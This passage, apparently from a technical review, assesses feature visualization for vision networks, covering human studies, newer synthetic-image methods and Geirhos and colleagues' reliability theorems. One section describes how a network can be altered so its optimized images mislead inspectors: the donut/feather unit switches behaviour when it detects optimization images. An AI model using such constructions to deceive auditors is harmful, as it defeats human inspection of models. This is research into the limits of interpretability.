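Neither task compares natural examples with synthetic images. Every participant saw an optimized image, nine strongly activating photographs and the heatmaps for those photographs together, so we cannot tell from the results which of them helped. Colin and colleagues could test this by giving some participants only the photographs and others only the optimized images. Participants would still click on photographs, but they would have no second image to rule out.

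## Occlusion tests and newer kinds of synthetic image

Someone who is wrong about what a unit responds to can still match photographs well, but is more likely to make mistakes when predicting the effect of a change. Suppose a unit's top photographs all show a bird on a branch, and a researcher makes two copies of one photograph, hiding the bird in one and the branch in the other. Someone who believes the unit responds to birds will expect the copy with the visible bird to activate it more, and someone who believes it responds to branches will expect the opposite. Because the copies are otherwise identical, their general resemblance to the reference images does little to help choose between them.

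### Hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, built an experiment on this idea. They used 18 units of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. For each unit, they took photographs that activated it very strongly and covered part of each with a plain square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried every position for the square and kept two copies, the one with the lowest activation and the one with the highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

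The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed 50 participants in each of five conditions, all of whom had passed checks that the researchers set in advance. Each participant saw one kind of reference:

- nine optimized images, made with the 2017 method
- nine of the photographs that activate the unit most
- a mixture of five such photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the patch that matters most to the unit
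- no references at all

People with no references were right 60% of the time. With optimized images, they were right 67% of the time (according to the paper's results section; the abstract gives 68%). With photographs, mixed references or blurred photographs, they were right between 66% and 67% of the time. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

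The same researchers also repeated the matching task online with 260 people and nine of the same units. People were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with optimized images. So photographs had a 19-point advantage when people chose between two different photographs, but no measurable advantage when they had to say which part of one photograph mattered. This suggests that much of the advantage in the matching task came from photographs resembling each other. Given the margins of error, the occlusion experiment could have missed a difference of five or six points, but not one of 19.

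The result also counts against optimized images. People who saw them did no better than people who saw ordinary photographs, and agreed less with one another about which copy to choose. Supporters of optimized images had argued that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, which is what this task tests.

### Guessing from the picture itself

People who saw no references had no information about the unit, yet they beat chance by ten points. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several simple rules that could explain this. One was to choose the copy in which the main object is still visible, and another was to choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area, such as a patch of blue sky. Each was right 63% of the time, only four points below people who had studied nine optimized images.

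The first rule may do better than 63%, which is the average of separate results from three of the researchers, who each judged which object was the main one. Using their majority judgment instead raises the rule's score to 70%, higher than participants achieved in any condition. The comparison is not quite fair because it pools three people's judgments, but it shows how much of the task a person can solve from the photograph alone.

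The correction for elimination used in the matching task also works here, with the accuracy of people who saw no references as the baseline. It gives (0.67 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.18, so by this estimate people got the answer from the references in fewer than one in five trials.

Carelessness among the crowd workers does not seem to explain their low scores. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, answered every trial themselves and were only one to six points more accurate.

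The blurred photographs showed people exactly which part of each reference mattered most, and this did not help, so finding that part was probably not the main difficulty. Either people could not tell what the visible patches had in common, or they could tell but did not know which square hid more of that common feature. If the second explanation is right, the task itself limited everyone's score, and better references could not have raised it much.

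### The limits of square patches

The squares probably limited the scores. Each was 90 pixels wide, 40% of the image's width, and covered 16% of its area. A square this large cannot hide a thin branch without hiding some of what surrounds it. It also cannot hide a texture that covers a whole animal, so a unit that responds to fur may lose about the same amount of activation wherever the square is placed. The two squares could also overlap.

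The difference in activation between the two copies varied widely, even though the researchers had chosen the two most extreme positions. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference. For one unit that appeared to respond to yellow and black, people did well with every kind of reference, but for many other units their accuracy was close to chance.

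A plain square is also unusual in photographs, so the network might react to the square itself. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for each image before and after adding the square. The labels agreed for 97.8% of images. This suggests that the square had little effect on the network's output, but it is weaker evidence about units in early layers, which might respond to the square's edges without affecting the final label.

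Zimmermann and colleagues suggest testing more complex edits next. An edit that followed the outline of the bird, for example, would separate it from the branch much more cleanly. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading of the 2021 result is that neither photographs nor optimized images helped people much in predicting the effect of a large, crude change.

### Fixing the frequencies

The optimized images in that experiment came from a method that was already four years old, and a better one might have helped people more. Fel and colleagues developed such a method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization).

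MACO relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to very fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. In photographs, the broad waves are strong and the fine ones weak. In the researchers' tests on a vision transformer, the older method produced images with far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have, and people see this excess as noise.

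MACO prevents it by setting every magnitude to its average across ImageNet photographs and optimizing only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))))]

Here r is the fixed set of magnitudes, φ is the set of phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The function τ crops the image at random and adds a little noise, a is the unit's activation, and E is the average over these random changes. The researchers optimized phase because earlier experiments had shown that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the researchers don't have to choose a penalty or tune λ.

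Because of this constraint, MACO cannot produce an image that shows a unit's response to an unusual amount of fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs. They also found that leaving out the cropping and the noise for one network raised the average activation of its output units from about 5 to about 12, but made the images less like photographs on both of their measures.

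They then tested MACO on 174 people with a version of the occlusion task, using three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. All the units were output units, each representing a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". Participants saw images from the older method, MACO images with or without a mask that fades out unimportant regions, or no images.

In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and even participants with no images were right 83% of the time. The square in the high-activation copy often covered only background, which made the answer obvious, so in the main study they put that square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

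MACO images helped people significantly more than either the older images or no images. Compared with no images, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with no images would be right about 75% of the time with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. The difference between masked and unmasked images was not significant. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks.

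The older method did not differ significantly from showing no images, but its images may still have helped. The reported differences imply that they multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise the same person's accuracy from 60% to 66%. This is almost the same as the improvement in 2021, which was statistically significant. The two studies are therefore consistent with a small benefit from the older images and a larger one from MACO.

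But the study did not include natural examples as a condition, so it cannot show whether MACO images are better or worse than photographs. Comparing its results with those from 2021 would not settle this either, because the networks, units and positions of the squares were all different. Output units are also an easy case, because anyone who recognizes broccoli in an optimized image knows what the "broccoli" output is for. A unit in the middle of a network may respond to something that has no name. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes a parallel study using meaningful directions inside the network instead of individual neurons.

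### Copying the statistics of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, bring synthetic images even closer to real ones. Their method adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images, rather than directly maximizing a unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the image crops that activate it most.

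The resulting images are much easier to recognize. The researchers made images for the output units of ResNet-50 and gave them to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. CLIP identified the intended class for 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. The MACO figure may be low partly because of how the researchers ran the method. In the same tests, ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of the MACO images. Fel and colleagues had made MACO images for a related network and reported that six other classifiers assigned the intended class to 82% to 97% of them.

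A VITAL image is less independent of the top photographs than an ordinary optimized image is. If the crops that activate a beak detector usually contain grass, an image optimized to match their statistics will tend to contain grass too. To address this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. This should remove some of the grass, but the image then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

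One task in their study of 58 people was to rate how well a synthetic image for a unit matched the crops that most activate that unit. Participants gave VITAL far more high ratings than MACO. Natural examples were the standard for comparison and were not rated themselves. VITAL copies the statistics of the top crops, which gives it an advantage when people judge images by their resemblance to those crops. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether it reveals what causes the unit to respond.

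### Ratings of images from a diffusion model

Newer methods also use much stronger image generators. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, nudges the picture at each step in the direction that raises the activation of a chosen SAE feature. (They derive it from a theory about how a feature changes the distribution of natural images.)

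The researchers compared the method with MACO and DiffExplainer in a small blinded study of 100 SAE features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating pictures. The researchers tuned all three methods to reach about the same activation as each feature's top four ImageNet photographs. Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear the shared element was from 1 to 4.

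The four people's average ratings were 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The paper's summary gives 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which are the averages for the first three people only. Both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. GPT-5.4 rated the three methods 2.90, 2.09 and 2.14, and Gemini rated them 3.09, 2.57 and 1.90.

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. One of the four human raters gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02, and that gap accounts for about three quarters of the average difference among the human raters. The other three preferred EnergyDPS by 0.13 to 0.42 points.

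The researchers used the top photographs to set the activation level, but the study did not include ratings of those photographs, so it cannot show whether EnergyDPS images are clearer than natural examples. The ratings also do not measure whether a description is right. Four sharp pictures of dogs on grass would get a high rating for "dogs" even if the feature responded to the grass.

The generator also affects the result, as it did in earlier methods that used one. When the researchers replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, an automated score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. An EnergyDPS image shows what a feature looks like among the pictures its generator tends to make.

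With this method, a researcher can choose how strongly to activate a feature. For one feature, weakly activating images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball. An image made only to maximize the activation would probably have shown the ball without the court. This is only one example, but it is the kind of omission Borowski and colleagues had worried about.

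### Amplifying and suppressing a feature

A synthetic image can also start from a real photograph and a change inside the network. Gu and colleagues developed a method that changes the activation of one SAE feature and then uses a decoder to turn the altered internal activity back into a picture. The network represents each small patch of the photograph as a vector h. If z is the feature's activation there and d is its direction, the altered vector is

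h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 amplify it. The researchers adjust the feature only in the patches where it is most active. They can then compare a picture in which the feature is weak with one in which it is strong.

For one bird feature, the natural examples suggested pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the pose of the tail, its prominence or a bird in flight. Amplifying the feature made the tail whiter in the reconstructed pictures, which favours the pale-feather explanation.

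To measure how much such pictures help, the researchers used the prediction benchmark in which a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, chooses which of two unseen photographs activates a feature more. They tested 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs each, for every combination of four datasets and two vision models. The vision model represents the two photographs in each pair very similarly overall, but one activates the feature less than 15% as strongly as the other. General resemblance therefore helps much less here than in the human matching experiments.

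The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Top" means the photographs that activate the feature most, "bottom" means the photographs that activate it least, and "reconstructions" means pictures with the feature suppressed and amplified.

| Dataset and vision model | Top | Top + reconstructions | Top + bottom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
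| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Unlike the studies of MACO and EnergyDPS, this one includes natural examples as a comparison. Adding reconstructions to the top photographs improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points in seven of the eight cases and reduced it by 3.3 points in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. The gains are small, but their consistency across the bird and car datasets suggests that they are real. Seeing the effect of a single feature should help most in those datasets, because they contain many similar images in which several visual properties often appear together.

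When only the top photographs were available, adding the bottom photographs for contrast helped more than adding reconstructions in all eight cases, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Reconstructions still added about one point on average when both kinds of photograph were available.

The benefit may also depend on showing the pictures themselves. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, GPT-5.6-Terra had to summarize the evidence in one sentence and then predict from that sentence alone. Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom photographs barely changed its accuracy, from 67.3% to 67.1%. When the model could look at the pictures directly, adding reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%.

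The benchmark has no condition with reconstructions alone, so it measures what they add to photographs but not which of the two is better evidence on its own. It also tests a language model rather than people, who might use the pictures differently.

One reason for the modest gains may be that the reconstructions often fail to show the intended change. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the vision model, the feature's activation rose or fell as intended only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, anyone comparing the pictures could draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature represents.

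## How reliable optimized images are

A person could understand an optimized image perfectly and still be wrong about the unit, if the unit processes photographs differently from the image. Experiments with human participants can't easily separate this problem from human error, because they test the image and the viewer together. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared optimized images directly with what a network does on photographs, without human participants.

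They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. Their formal definition describes the reverse failure. It calls a method m unreliable if there are two units u and v such that

m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently on the relevant data

Either failure would mislead a researcher, who might think that two units with the same job do different things, or that two units with different jobs are duplicates.

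Taken literally, the formal definition rules out almost any short summary of a unit, including a set of photographs. Two units can respond most strongly to the same nine photographs but differ in their responses to thousands of others. The practical question is how much the behaviour that optimized images suggest differs from how units behave in real networks.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues first altered networks to make their optimized images misleading. They changed InceptionV1 so that optimized images for units in its last layer showed unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also changed a ResNet-50 so that all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical optimized images, and its accuracy stayed the same. On 5,878 photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes, the altered InceptionV1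 gave the same answers as the original 98.6% of the time, and the altered ResNet-50 did so 100% of the time.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2025) reports that feature visualizations can be manipulated without changing a network's architecture, and proposes a defence. Using photographs instead does not avoid the problem, since Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that someone can also change which natural examples activate a unit most.

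All of these results require someone who controls the network and wants to mislead. A regulator inspecting a company's model could realistically face this, and Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on optimized images. Researchers who trained the network themselves have less reason to worry. But the results also show that a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine what its optimized images look like, so an ordinary network's optimized images could misrepresent how it responds to photographs without anyone intending it.

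### Comparing activity layer by layer

To find out whether they do, Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They reasoned that if an optimized image for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do.

To compare two images, they recorded all of a layer's activations for each image and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is high when the activations fall in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They then averaged the correlations for three kinds of pair:

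- two photographs of the same class (S)
- two photographs of different classes (D)
- an optimized image and a photograph of its class (V)

The score for the layer is

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

A score of 1 means the optimized cat image is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to one another. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is.

The researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. They left out photographs the network misclassified. Even so, they had to sample the pairs, because comparing photographs across all 1,000 classes in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years.

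The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how neural networks process natural images.

### What a low score proves

This conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A photograph of a pizza would also score about 0 against photographs of cats, even though it is a natural image. The result shows only that an optimized cat image has little in common with cat photographs in these layers. The network may still process it much as it processes other photographs.

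Scores in the earliest layers also deserve little weight. These layers respond to edges and colours, which two photographs of cats may not share much more than a cat and a pizza do. S and D can then be very close, and small errors in V have a large effect on the score. The researchers dropped the few layers in which S and D differed by less than 0.01. But in a layer where they differed by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in V would still move the score by half the length of the scale. (They smoothed the scores across neighbouring layers, which helps with random errors.)

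The layout of the images also complicates the comparison. The comparison for the largest layer used 802,816 values per image, so the researchers evidently compared full grids of activations instead of averaging each channel first. An optimized image that repeats eyes and fur all over the frame could activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Photographs tend to have the subject near the middle, so even unrelated photographs are somewhat alike. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the low score comes from layout.

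The optimized images might also fail only because they differ from the images the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating S and D with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer dataset with the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of those classes. If unfamiliarity were the explanation, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should also have had low similarity. They were more similar to each other than optimized images were to photographs of their class, except in the last few layers.

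This makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original check compares an optimized image with familiar photographs. Two unfamiliar photographs could be similar to each other and still differ greatly from anything in ImageNet. The researchers acknowledge that optimized images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If drawings that the network classifies correctly also scored near 0, a low score would reflect an image's style more than whether the image explains the unit.

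### Different routes to the same features

Even if a later version of the check corrected for all of this, it might still give low scores early in the network and high scores near the output. Whether that pattern is a fault depends on what a researcher wants from the image.

A line drawing and a photograph of a cat have different edges and colours, but both can activate units for ears and whiskers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in these low-level features. They object to the low scores in the middle of the network, where *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond to parts of objects. If an optimized image and a photograph activate the "cat" output through different parts, the optimized image is a poor guide to how the network recognizes the cat in the photograph.

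The low scores are therefore most damaging to attempts to trace the steps from pixels to an answer. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a certain pattern can activate a unit, because that person can measure the activation directly. Geirhos and colleagues ran the check only on output units, and on one network, so the scores provide little evidence about optimized images for units in the middle of a network, which are often the ones researchers most want to understand.

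High scores near the output are not strong evidence for optimized images either. The optimization raises the output for the class, so some resemblance in the last layers is expected, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that different paths can still lead to similar activations there.

In other networks, even this late resemblance may be missing. Görgün and colleagues made optimized images for ResNet-50 with a method based on the one from 2017, and the network assigned only 21% of them to the intended class. They also drew a two-dimensional map of activity in the layer just before the output for five dog breeds. The photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed, while the optimized images for all five breeds fell on a single point away from any photograph. Such maps distort distances, and better settings might have produced better images, but the result is a reason not to assume the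 rise in InceptionV1 is typical.

### Why a high score is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, because a misleading image could pass it. In their example, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the check but give no hint that the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

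The check could even favour the misleading image. An image showing only grass would explain the unit better, but it would probably be less similar to photographs of cows on grass than the realistic image is, and so get a lower score. The check therefore penalizes optimized images for leaving out mere correlates, even though leaving them out was the original reason for using such images.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a unit's top photographs would also pass the check because they are photographs. They would pass even if they were misleading about what causes the unit to activate.

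According to Zhou and colleagues, a set of images that explains a feature must both activate it strongly and stay close to the distribution of natural images, and these goals often conflict. The check by Geirhos and colleagues mainly concerns the second goal.

### A method that passes

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies a version of the check to a newer kind of image. The method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for

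x* = argmax [a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖]

where a(x) is the activation that the researchers want to raise and h(x) is the network's activity in a chosen layer. The second term penalizes an image for producing activity in that layer that differs from the photograph's. The result looks like the original photograph with some details exaggerated.

The researchers measured how closely activity for these images correlated with activity for photographs of the same class, averaged over all layers. Conventional optimized images again did badly. The accentuated images correlated more closely with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another.

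An artificial image can resemble photographs more closely, in the activity it produces, than they resemble each other. Suppose the activity for each cat photograph combines a pattern common to all cats with independent variation, and each accounts for half of the variance. Two photographs will then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image that produced only the common pattern would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each photograph. A very high score can therefore mean that an image is unusually typical of its class, but it isn't evidence that the image explains the network better than a photograph would.

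Passing the test is also partly built into the method, since the penalty keeps the network's activity close to its activity for a real photograph. Starting from a photograph was not enough, because when the researchers set λ to 0, the images drifted towards conventional optimized images and their scores fell. With a very large λ, scores were excellent in early layers but worse in later ones, so a moderate penalty worked best. The penalty doesn't fully explain the high scores, because some high-scoring images did not stay close to their starting photograph. Still, a method that optimizes for natural activity will tend to do well on a test of natural activity, so passing is weaker evidence than it would be for a method designed without that goal.

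*Feature Accentuation* also shows how such images can mislead. The researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the network's output for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. The iguana acquired details of a bus. Someone looking at the result might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original photograph. The researchers therefore recommend fading out the parts of the image that did not contribute to the activation in the original photograph.

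They also tested whether the images help people. Participants saw a photograph that activated a feature strongly but that the network represented differently from the feature's top photographs. They then had to choose which of two similar photographs also activated the feature strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The researchers report a significant advantage for accentuated images (p = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about five points for each percentage. Even if the advantage is real, people shown images that passed the check did only a little better than chance.

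### Forming and confirming hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images for exploration, which their conference poster describes as generating hypotheses, but not for confirmation. They also ask researchers who propose new visualization methods to run the check. They recommend combining optimized images with natural examples, but warn that even the combination may not be reliable.

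The case against using optimized images as confirmation is strong, although the check is not the best argument for it. If the only evidence that a unit detects fur is an optimized image that looks like fur, the researcher has not tested whether fur in photographs activates the unit, or whether something else does too. This holds even if the image has a perfect score. The altered networks and the theorems in the same paper also support the case, because they show that the same optimized image can be compatible with very different behaviour on photographs.

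A strong activation can confirm little about what part of a model represents. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimized for the part of a brain-activity model that corresponds to the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The image activated that part about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did, but the researchers caution that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. Neuroscientists already knew what the region responds to. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have to compare real faces with other photographs to find out whether the face-like parts of the image mattered.

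The evidence for using optimized images in exploration is weaker. They have helped in individual cases, such as when they first suggested the captioning network's fault with birds and branches. A wrong hypothesis also does relatively little harm at this stage, provided that somebody tests it. But Geirhos and colleagues did not measure how often hypotheses from optimized images turn out to be right, or whether photographs would have suggested better ones. People's better predictions with natural examples suggest that photographs may often be the better place to start. To find out, researchers could write hypotheses about the same units from optimized images alone and from photographs alone, then test both sets on photographs edited to remove the supposed cause.

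## Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Natural examples and optimized images both come from searching for the input that activates a unit most. The searches cover different images under different rules, so they can produce different results for the same unit even when both are done correctly.

### Two searches for a maximum

Let a(x) be the unit's activation for an image x, let D be the dataset, and let X be the set of all possible images. The top natural example is

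x_nat = argmax over x in D of a(x)

and the optimized image is

x_opt = argmax over x in X of [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is the penalty for looking unnatural and λ is its weight. Dataset search is the special case in which R is zero for every image in D and infinite for every other image. Four differences between the searches can make their results diverge.

The two kinds of evidence disagree partly because the methods search different ranges of images. There are more than 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, while ImageNet's training set contains about 1.28 million photographs. If the most informative image is not among those photographs, dataset search can only return the best one available. Optimization can reach it in principle, but in practice it finds a nearby local maximum that depends on the starting noise.

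The penalty matters too. Because every photograph in D also belongs to X, a perfect optimizer would guarantee that

a(x_opt) ≥ a(x_nat) − λ[R(x_nat) − R(x_opt)]

Without a penalty, the optimized image must activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. With a penalty, the optimized image can activate the unit less than a photograph does, as long as its lower penalty makes up the difference. Two researchers who choose different penalties can therefore get different images from the same unit.

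Optimized images also tend to reach much more extreme activations, about ten times those of the top photographs in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. A unit may behave differently at that level than it ever does on photographs. The gap varies between networks, and Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller one in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where some units responded slightly more strongly to certain photographs than to their optimized images.

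A higher activation does not make an image clearer, either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* reports several runs of the same optimization for the face region of a brain-activity model. The run with the highest activation did not produce the most recognizable face, so the paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye. For a unit whose role is unknown, choosing by eye would favour images that match what the researcher expected to see.

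Some properties nearly always occur together in photographs, so dataset search will usually return images that have both. Optimization can produce an image that strengthens one property and leaves out the other.

### A unit that responds to stitching

A small invented unit shows how these differences work. Let s be the strength of stitching in an image and r its roundness, on a scale where a baseball has 1 of each. The unit computes

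a = 2s + 0.5r

so a baseball scores 2.5. (The example simplifies the baseball-or-stripes unit from *Feature Visualization*.) Suppose that baseballs are the only images in the dataset with strong stitching. They will then fill the top examples, and a researcher will probably label the unit "baseballs". Any two weights that add up to 2.5 would give the baseballs the same score, so these photographs cannot show which property matters more.

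Now suppose a researcher optimizes an image under a penalty that limits s + r to 5. Each point of stitching adds 2 to the activation and each point of roundness adds 0.5, so the best image has s = 5 and r = 0. Its activation is 10, four times that of a baseball, and it shows only stitches. The label "stitching" is closer to the truth, but the image doesn't show that roundness also has an effect.

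A different penalty gives a different image. If R is s² + r² and λ is 0.2, the maximum is at s = 5 and r = 1.25, with a score of 10.625. Some roundness is now visible, and the ratio of stitching to roundness is 4 to 1, the same as the ratio of their weights. Suppose the penalty instead limits the total to 5 but counts stitching five times, perhaps to discourage fine lines. Each point of the allowance then adds 0.4 to the score if used for stitching and 0.5 if used for roundness, so the optimized image is a plain ball.

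Edited photographs show which properties the unit responds to. A baseball with its stitches erased scores 0.5, and a stitched cube scores 2.0. If the unit detected baseballs, the order would be reversed, since the erased baseball looks much more like a baseball than the cube does. The two scores also add up to 2.5, the score of the intact baseball, which suggests that the properties contribute separately. A unit that computed 2.5 × s × r would give intact baseballs the same score but would give 0 for both edited images.

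### A pattern that no photograph contains

In that example, optimization came closer to the truth than the photographs did. One more term can reverse this. Let c be the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern that never occurs in photographs, and suppose the unit computes

a = 2s + 0.5r + 3c

Every photograph has c = 0, so the photographs' activations stay the same, and so do the top examples. The edited baseball still scores 0.5 and the stitched cube 2.0. But an optimizer with a total allowance of 5 for the three properties will now put all of it into the checkerboard, for a score of 15, and the image will contain no stitches.

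The checkerboard does activate the unit, so the image shows a real cause of activation, but it is useless for explaining how the unit responds to photographs. A penalty that counted the checkerboard twice would bring the stitches back, because each point of the allowance would then add only 1.5 through the checkerboard. But a researcher has to know which patterns occur in real images to choose that penalty.

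Geirhos and colleagues built units of this kind into real networks. They made the optimized images for 512 units of a ResNet-50 nearly identical by adding a term to each unit's output, with a negative constant large enough to keep the term at zero for photographs. Optimization pushes the activation past the point where the term switches on, and the term then dominates the image. In the network trained to resist adversarial examples, the activations for photographs and optimized images were too close together to keep the term at zero for all photographs. The researchers had to let it switch on for about the top 1% of activations, which lowered the network's accuracy from 63.92% to 63.78%.

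Their alteration of InceptionV1 separated the two kinds of evidence completely. In one example, a unit that responds to feathers in photographs has the optimized image of a donut. A small classifier outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an image from any stage of an optimization. The altered unit computes

max(0, donut − kE) + max(0, feather + kE − k)

where "donut" and "feather" are the activations of two existing units and k is a number larger than either. For a photograph, the donut term is zero and only the feather activation remains. For an optimized image, only the donut activation remains. The classifier was right for 99.49% of held-out images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that a network with this property exists whenever natural images and the images produced during optimization do not overlap.

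### What a maximum reveals about a function

These units are deliberate constructions, and a better method of optimization might avoid them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore asked what anyone could learn from a unit's extremes even if the optimization worked perfectly. They treat the unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect pair of optimized images supplies

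Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. A researcher then uses some rule P to turn this information into a predicted activation for every other image. The rule could be a formula or a person's judgment. Its error is the largest one it makes on any image:

‖f − P(Φ(f))‖ = max over x of |f(x) − P(Φ(f))(x)|

Proposition 1 describes a very simple rule, which is to predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image. This rule ignores what the optimized images look like, and it can never be wrong by more than half the range:

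‖f − P(Φ(f))‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

According to Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee anything better. Take any rule P and any function f from one of several broad classes, including neural networks. The same class contains another function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − P(Φ(f′))‖ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, predicting only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the midpoint. For any rule and any f that is not constant, there is again an f′ with the same extremes, and an image x for which the rule chooses the wrong side:

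f′(x) > m but P(Φ(f′))(x) ≤ m, or the reverse

Two units can have identical optimized images but respond very differently to photographs. For example, let x be the amount of fur in an image, from 0 to 1. One unit computes f(x) = x. Another computes g(x), which also increases throughout but reaches only 0.01 at x = 0.98 before climbing steeply to 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their optimized images are the same. But for a photograph with a moderate amount of fur, such as x = 0.6, the first unit's activation is 0.6 and the second's is only about 0.006.

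Any rule must make the same prediction for both units, because the information it uses is the same for both. At x = 0.98 their activations are 0.98 and 0.01, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.485 for one of them. Making the bend in g sharper brings this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a similar pair of functions.

The table shows what a researcher can reliably predict from the extremes, given some prior knowledge about the function. "No" means that for almost every function in the class, there is another function in the class with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong.

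| What the researcher knows about the function | Exact activation? | Approximate activation? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes average loss on some data | No | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of change in the input (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only for small L |
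| It consists of pieces that are each affine | No | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

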